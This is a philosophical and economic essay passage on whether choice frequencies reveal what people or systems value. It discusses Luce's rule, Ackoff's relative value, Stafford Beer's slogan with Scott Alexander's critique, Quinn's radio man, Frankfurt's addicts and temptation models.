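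Suppose a customer thinks carefully one time in five and considers rye the best of four loaves. The rye comes in a plain wrapper, so when she isn't thinking carefully, it has a weight of 1 and each of the other loaves has a weight of 3. When she can have rye or one other loaf, she takes rye with probability 0.8 × ¼ + 0.2 = 0.4. The table also covers larger selections.

| Loaves on offer | Rye | Each of the others |
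|---|---|---|
| Rye and one other | 40% | 60% |
| Rye and two others | 31% | 34% |
| Rye and three others | 28% | 24% |

An observer who had seen only the smaller selections would rank rye last, and would wrongly expect her to choose it least often from all four. Masatlioglu and Vu conclude that ranking what is good for people by how often they choose it can be misleading. In their model, a clue to the right ranking is that the odds of rye against another loaf rise from 0.67 to 0.92 to 1.17 as the selection grows, whereas Luce's rule would keep them constant.

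The clue is useful but doesn't prove that rye is best. Adding the blue bus also raised the car's odds against the red bus, because the buses were alike. A customer whose tastes changed from day to day could produce exactly the percentages in the table without ever making a mistake. To conclude that rye is best for her, we have to believe that one choice in five shows what she really wants and the other four don't.

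The model fits some real data well. In an experiment by Roelofsma and Read, 88 people chose between sums of money at different dates. Of these, 68 per cent preferred 7 guilders in one week to 8 guilders in two weeks, and 83 per cent preferred 8 guilders in two weeks to 9 guilders in four. From these two figures, Luce's rule predicts that 91 per cent would prefer the 7 guilders to the 9, but only 59 per cent did. When Masatlioglu and Vu fitted their model to all six questions, it gave 63 per cent for this choice and fitted the data much better overall than the logit model, with an adjusted R² of 0.95 against 0.45. The result is good evidence against applying Luce's rule to this group. But each person answered each question only once, so it can't show that any one person sometimes thinks carefully and sometimes doesn't.

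### When relative values are right

With two outcomes, Ackoff's measure gives the right order if the chooser knows what she is getting and her errors are equally likely to favour either outcome, but it may give only the order. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), the most basic assumptions about noise imply only that a person who usually chooses a safe option over a risky one should also usually value it more highly. Both frequencies should be above one half, but one might be 0.55 and the other 0.95. With three or more outcomes, near-duplicates can make the order wrong. A perfectly consistent chooser also always picks her favourite, so the other outcomes tie at 0. An observer can learn the rest of her ranking by offering the outcomes in pairs.

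Whether the ratios are right depends on what they are used for. If Luce's rule holds, the ratio between two relative values equals the ratio between two weights, and it stays the same when other options are added or removed. That is enough to predict how often the goat will choose food from a new selection. But Ackoff also used relative values to calculate the value of uncertain situations, and for this they may be wrong even when Luce's rule holds perfectly.

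Suppose the goat takes food 60 per cent of the time, shade 30 per cent and water 10 per cent. By Ackoff's formula, an even chance of food or water is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35, which is more than the 0.3 that shade is worth. On the logit model with a noise scale of 1, the utilities are the logarithms of the weights. If we set water at 0, shade has a utility of ln 3 = 1.10 and food ln 6 = 1.79. The gamble is then worth 0.90, so the goat should usually prefer the shade. A different noise scale would multiply these utilities by the same number and leave their order unchanged. The goat's choices between certain outcomes fit both calculations, but the keeper can find out which is better by offering it a choice between the gamble and shade.

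Relative values don't give the order or the ratios when errors favour one outcome, as with the plainly wrapped rye, or when a rare need is much more urgent than a common one. They can also mislead an observer who pools different people's choices, as they would for a herd of goats with opposite tastes. In *Is Complexity the Problem?*, nine of the consistent subjects ranked fruit snacks above a 3 Musketeers bar and the bar above M&M's, while six ranked them in the opposite order. Pooling these 15 people's choices would give fruit snacks a relative value of 0.6 against M&M's.

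## Does producing an outcome amount to valuing it?

Regularly producing an outcome is not enough to show that a creature values it. A goat that chooses the gate with food seven times in ten also leaves hoofprints there seven times in ten. Nobody would say that it values the hoofprints, but an observer who only counted results would have as much evidence for that as for its valuing the food. To show that the goat *seeks* the food, the observer has to test it where getting food and leaving hoofprints no longer go together. Even that might not show that the goat values the food, because some philosophers think a creature can seek something it does not value at all.

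### The purpose of a system is what it does

The British management consultant Stafford Beer argued that the purpose of a system is what it does. He used this phrase in his 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise* and in many later talks. In *What is cybernetics?* (2002), an address in Spain, he called it "bald fact" and a better starting point than good intentions or moral judgements. According to Quality Digest, he held that a good observer works out a system's purpose from its actions and the state they lead to.

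Beer's examples suggest that he didn't mean this as an accusation. He once needed a part for his car and found that the manufacturer supplied garages by transferring parts from one to another, so slowly that other things broke while he waited. He guessed that for the company this was a way to tie up less money in spares, but for him it was a system for not supplying them. He accepted that observers attribute purposes to systems, so he could give the same system two purposes without claiming that the company wanted to leave its customers without parts.

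Other people use the slogan as an accusation, saying for example that a police force that keeps failing to solve crimes must want criminals to get away. In April 2025 Scott Alexander criticized this way of talking in *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He pointed out that, taken literally, the slogan implies that the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two thirds of its patients, and that the purpose of New York's buses is to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide.

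Many readers defended the slogan, and Alexander answered them in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (2025). If the hospital expected to cure 70 per cent of its patients next year, its managers would probably adopt a cheap policy that raised the rate further, and would never try to bring it back down to two thirds. We can predict both if we assume that the hospital tries to cure as many people as it can. Iran's intelligence service has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme, but we can still predict that it will question security staff and intercept Israeli messages if we assume that it is trying to keep them out.

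These are good arguments against inferring purpose from results alone, but not against inferring it from behaviour. Both arguments depend on how a system would respond if something moved it towards or away from its supposed goal, which Powers tested with his four bars.

Alexander has a different objection to observers who look only at a system's outputs. When President Biden banned Nvidia from sending advanced chips to China, he might have wanted to slow down Chinese AI, to hurt Nvidia's chief executive or to keep Chinese people from playing video games. The ban alone is consistent with all three. Alexander is sure of the first because he also considers what Biden said, who lobbied him and what policymakers were thinking about. Much of this evidence is also behaviour, at least for someone like Singer who counts speech as behaviour, so Alexander is mainly objecting to observers who consider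 too little behaviour.

Aashish Reddy replied in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes…* (2025) by distinguishing people's goals from systems' purposes. The founders, leaders and staff of an institution may all want different things, so we can't simply take one person's goal as the institution's purpose. Reddy would infer a system's purpose from its results only when they come from how the system is organised, not from the difficulty of its task. A civil service that rewards caution could change its incentives and get different results, but no hospital could cure everyone. This restriction is sensible, but it doesn't exclude side effects that the system could change, such as pollution from a city's buses when the city could buy cleaner ones.

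*The purpose of a system is what it rewards*, an essay of July 2025, deals with side effects better. Written by a former Meta employee, it argues that the company's purpose was to keep people looking at screens and clicking on advertisements, because Meta judged its employees by that. By this test, emitting carbon dioxide is not a purpose of a bus company, because the company doesn't reward its drivers for it. One reader added that carrying passengers helps keep the buses running the next year, whereas the emissions do not. But an organisation may reward one thing because it cannot measure the thing it values. A school that pays teachers for exam results may care only about what the pupils learn, and we could test this by offering it a better measure of learning and seeing whether it switches.

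### With and without the side effect

Leah Libresco Sargeant, another of Alexander's readers, proposed a more general test. She took it from the Catholic principle of double effect, which permits some acts with a bad effect if, among other conditions, the person does not intend that effect. She asks whether the system would happily switch to a way of doing the good without the bad if it could.

Suppose a baker's oven fills the street with the smell of bread every working day. A record of results would show the smell as often as the bread. The smell may be a side effect, the baker may count on it to attract customers, or he may want it for its own sake. To tell these cases apart, an observer could offer him a free filter for his chimney and a machine that makes the smell without baking. The table shows what the baker should choose in each case.

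| Choice | The smell is a side effect | The smell is a means to get customers | The smell is an end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread with the smell or without it | Either | With | With |
| The same, with equally many customers either way | Either | Either | With |
| After he retires, the smell or no smell | Either | Either | The smell |

Ackoff's measure includes this test if the observer lists the outcomes properly. Outcomes have to exclude one another, so the list must be bread with the smell, bread without it, the smell alone and neither, rather than just "bread" and "the smell". The baker must also be able to get each of them for certain. If the smell is a side effect, he might take bread with it half the time and bread without it half the time. Both then have a relative value of 0.5, so the smell adds nothing to the value of the bread. An observer who followed Beer's slogan would record only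 that the smell occurred every day.

The baker might also refuse the filter because he doesn't want builders on his roof. The observer could check this by offering him a move to one of two shops that are identical except that one already has a filter. Sometimes an apparent side effect is part of the aim. A climber who turns down a free ride to the summit has shown that the effort was more than a means to the view.

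Alexander found Sargeant's test interesting but doubted that it always makes sense for organisations. Suppose a charity could help the poor just as well without paying its chief executive. The board, staff and donors might want to stop paying the salary, while the chief executive did not. Ackoff could treat the charity as a single chooser and see what it did. If the chief executive can block the change, the charity as now organised seeks to pay the salary as well as to help the poor, although most of its members don't want to pay it. This answers the question, but the answer could change as soon as the chief executive left.

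### Radios and racquets

In 1993 the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees that is off. He doesn't do it to hear music, news or anything else, and he sees nothing good in a radio being on. We can add that he checks the plug when the switch doesn't work, and that he turns radios on even when the sound is muted. He then passes the usual tests for seeking an end. If he turns on 19 out of 20 radios when he could just as easily leave them off, a radio being on has a relative value of 0.95 to him.

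Quinn was attacking the idea that a desire is only a disposition to act, yet can give someone a reason to act. He thought that this man had no reason to turn on the radios. It would be just as odd to say that the man values their being on, but philosophers disagree about what he lacks. Some think he lacks a judgement that turning them on has some merit, while others think he lacks a feeling. If a silent radio made him uneasy, or he looked forward to switching it on, his behaviour would make sense. An observer might see this difference in the man's face, but would miss it by watching only the radios.

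*Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) draws a general distinction between wanting and valuing. A person's wants are whatever moves her to act, while her values depend on her judgements about what is worth doing. In one example, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. He sees no value at all in the injury, rather than seeing some value in it that other things outweigh.

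Ackoff's measure agrees with Watson as long as the squash player controls himself. The player never hits his opponent, so hitting him has a relative value of 0. But when somebody acts on a want of this kind, the measure assigns a positive value to an outcome that, by Watson's distinction, the person may not value.

### The unwilling addict

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who hates his addiction and struggles against it, but whose craving is too strong for him. Frankfurt compared him with a willing addict, who is glad to have the craving. Suppose both men can choose between the drug and a glass of water every evening, and each takes the drug 95 times in a hundred. The drug then has a relative value of 0.95 to both of them.

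Frankfurt thought the difference was that the unwilling addict wants his craving not to move him. Watson objected that this is just one more desire, and that a desire about another desire doesn't necessarily represent the person's own view. He thought the difference was that the addict judges the drug not worth taking.

A defender of Ackoff can accept all this, because a high relative value need not imply that the system judges the outcome good. If it did, we could hardly apply relative value to goats. A hospital deciding how securely to lock its drug cupboard needs to know the 0.95, not what the addict thinks of himself. Decision theorists can say the same about utility, since a higher utility for the drug means only that the addict ranks it above water.

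The reply is sound, but it limits what we can do with relative values. Suppose the addict looks for the drug every evening, finds it half the time and otherwise drinks water. By Ackoff's formula, his state has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. A dealer who raises his chance of finding the drug to 0.9 raises the expected value to 0.86, so the dealer's degree of cooperation with him is 0.36. A friend who hides the drug and lowers the chance to 0.1 reduces the expected value to 0.14, and so is in conflict with the addict to the same degree, even if the addict begged him to hide it.

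Mentalists find the case harder. Hausman holds that preferences, together with beliefs and constraints, determine what people choose, so he has to say that the addict prefers the drug. But Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, report that Hausman also regards preferences as more like judgements than feelings, and lists addiction among the flaws that can distort preferences. This suggests that the addict compared the drug and the water wrongly, but the addict may think that he compared them correctly and then failed to act on the result.

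Philosophers from Thomas Aquinas to Anscombe have held that nobody can seek something without seeing some good in it, according to KALW's radio programme *Weird Wants* (2023). On this view, the addict must see something good in the drug, if only relief, and Quinn's man does not really want the radios on. Others, such as Michael Stocker and David Velleman, deny that people always act for what seems good to them. People sometimes seem to enjoy doing something because it is pointless or forbidden. A defender of the older view can answer that a boy who breaks a window because it is forbidden sees some good in defiance. But if every attraction counts as seeing some good, it is hard to imagine what could refute the view.

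Behaviourists may welcome the claim that people can pursue ends they see no good in, because it lets them say that a man has a purpose without asking what he thinks of it. But the claim also weakens the inference from purpose to value. If it is true, showing that an addict seeks a drug doesn't show that he values it.

### Whether a true preference lies underneath

Some theorists keep the link between choice and value by saying that a person values what she would choose if nothing distorted her choices. Infante and colleagues find this idea in much of behavioural economics. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, for example, consider what people would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues think these theorists picture an *inner rational agent* trapped in a faulty psychological shell. The theorists use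 psychology to explain the faults, but they don't explain how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences should be consistent.

The main example in "Preference purification and the inner rational agent" is a man called Joe, who chooses between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is more prominent on the counter. To find his true preference, we are supposed to ask what he would choose without his limitations. The paper therefore introduces SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But there may be no correct way to weigh health against enjoyment, in which case he can't work out which is better. He still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning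 if he follows it. So Joe may have no true preference to discover.

Ackoff's definition allows an outcome's relative value to differ between environments. If Joe takes the cake 80 per cent of the time when it is at the front and 20 per cent when it is at the back, cake has a relative value of 0.8 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second. An observer who averaged these figures would get 0.5 and might wrongly conclude that Joe was indifferent wherever the cake stood.

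It can be hard to say which choice is the mistake. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. It seems irrational for ownership to make such a difference, but we can't tell from the two figures whether the first is too low or the second too high.

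A defender of true preferences could point to Savage, who changed his mind about a pair of choices and thought he had corrected an error. He had at first preferred 500,000 dollars for certain to a gamble that paid 2,500,000 dollars with probability 0.1, 500,000 with probability 0.89 and otherwise nothing. He had also preferred a 0.1 chance of 2,500,000 dollars to a 0.11 chance of 500,000. If nothing has a utility of 0, 500,000 dollars a utility of 1 and 2,500,000 dollars a utility of v, the first preference requires

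1 > 0.1v + 0.89, so v < 1.1,

and the second requires

0.1v > 0.11, so v > 1.1.

Savage then imagined that 100 lottery tickets decided the prizes. In each pair, the two options differed only if one of the first 11 tickets came up. He asked himself what he would prefer in that case, chose the certain 500,000 dollars, and reversed his second preference. Infante and colleagues accept that he could reasonably settle the matter this way, but see no reason to think it was the only correct way. Someone else might have trusted the second preference more and reversed the first. Savage may therefore have formed a consistent preference by this reasoning, rather than discovered one he already had.

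The argument is convincing for mugs and cake, but it doesn't show that choices are never mistakes. Infante and colleagues agree that someone who pays more than necessary for exactly the same energy has probably made a mistake. They also accept that a model with two conflicting mental systems may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit, or a former user who avoids things that might set off a relapse. Unlike Joe, the unwilling addict objects to one of his own choices.

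### Resisting temptation and paying to avoid it

To find out whether an addict objects to his own drug use, an observer can look at what he does when the drug isn't in front of him. He may throw away his supply, walk home by a longer route to avoid his dealer, or pay a neighbour 20 pounds to keep the drug until morning. A willing addict would not do these things just to avoid taking the drug.

In 2001 Gul and Pesendorfer proposed a model of such behaviour, in which each option has an ordinary utility u and a temptation value v. A set of options is then worth

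U = max(u + v) − max(v),

where each maximum covers all the options in the set. Suppose water has a u of 5 and a v of 0, and the drug has a u of 0 and a v of 3. An evening with only water is worth 5. An evening with both is worth 5 − 3 = 2, because the man drinks the water but finds it hard to resist the drug. If the drug's v is 8, he takes it, and the evening is worth 8 − 8 = 0. Either man would pay to keep the drug out of the house. So his payment shows that he expects the drug to tempt him, but not whether he would give in. To learn that, the observer has to watch an evening when the drug is there.

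The payment also doesn't show that he judges the drug bad. He may be afraid of the police, which the observer could test by finding out what he does where the drug is legal. A person can even guard against the thing he values. A miser who thinks he ought to eat a proper lunch may still leave his wallet at home to make sure he doesn't buy one. If the observer took this as resistance to temptation, he would wrongly conclude that the miser thinks he ought to skip lunch.

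An addict may also have given up the struggle. After twenty failed attempts to stop, he no longer hides the drug or avoids his dealer. He takes the drug as regularly as the willing addict does, but he still thinks his life would be better without it. He might say so if asked. If he doesn't, the observer could offer both men a pill that ends the craving without effort. The defeated addict would probably take the pill, and the willing one would probably refuse it.

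Quinn's man might not care whether he took a pill that stopped him turning on radios. Someone who valued radios being on should refuse the pill, since fewer would be on afterwards, and he might also pay for timers to switch on radios in houses he will never visit. But we can imagine a man who does both and still sees nothing good in radios being on. A behaviourist could say that this man values their being on, whatever he thinks about it, while a follower of Quinn could say that he merely has more dispositions than Quinn's man, none of which makes sense to him. Offering him more choices wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both sides could agree about everything he would do.
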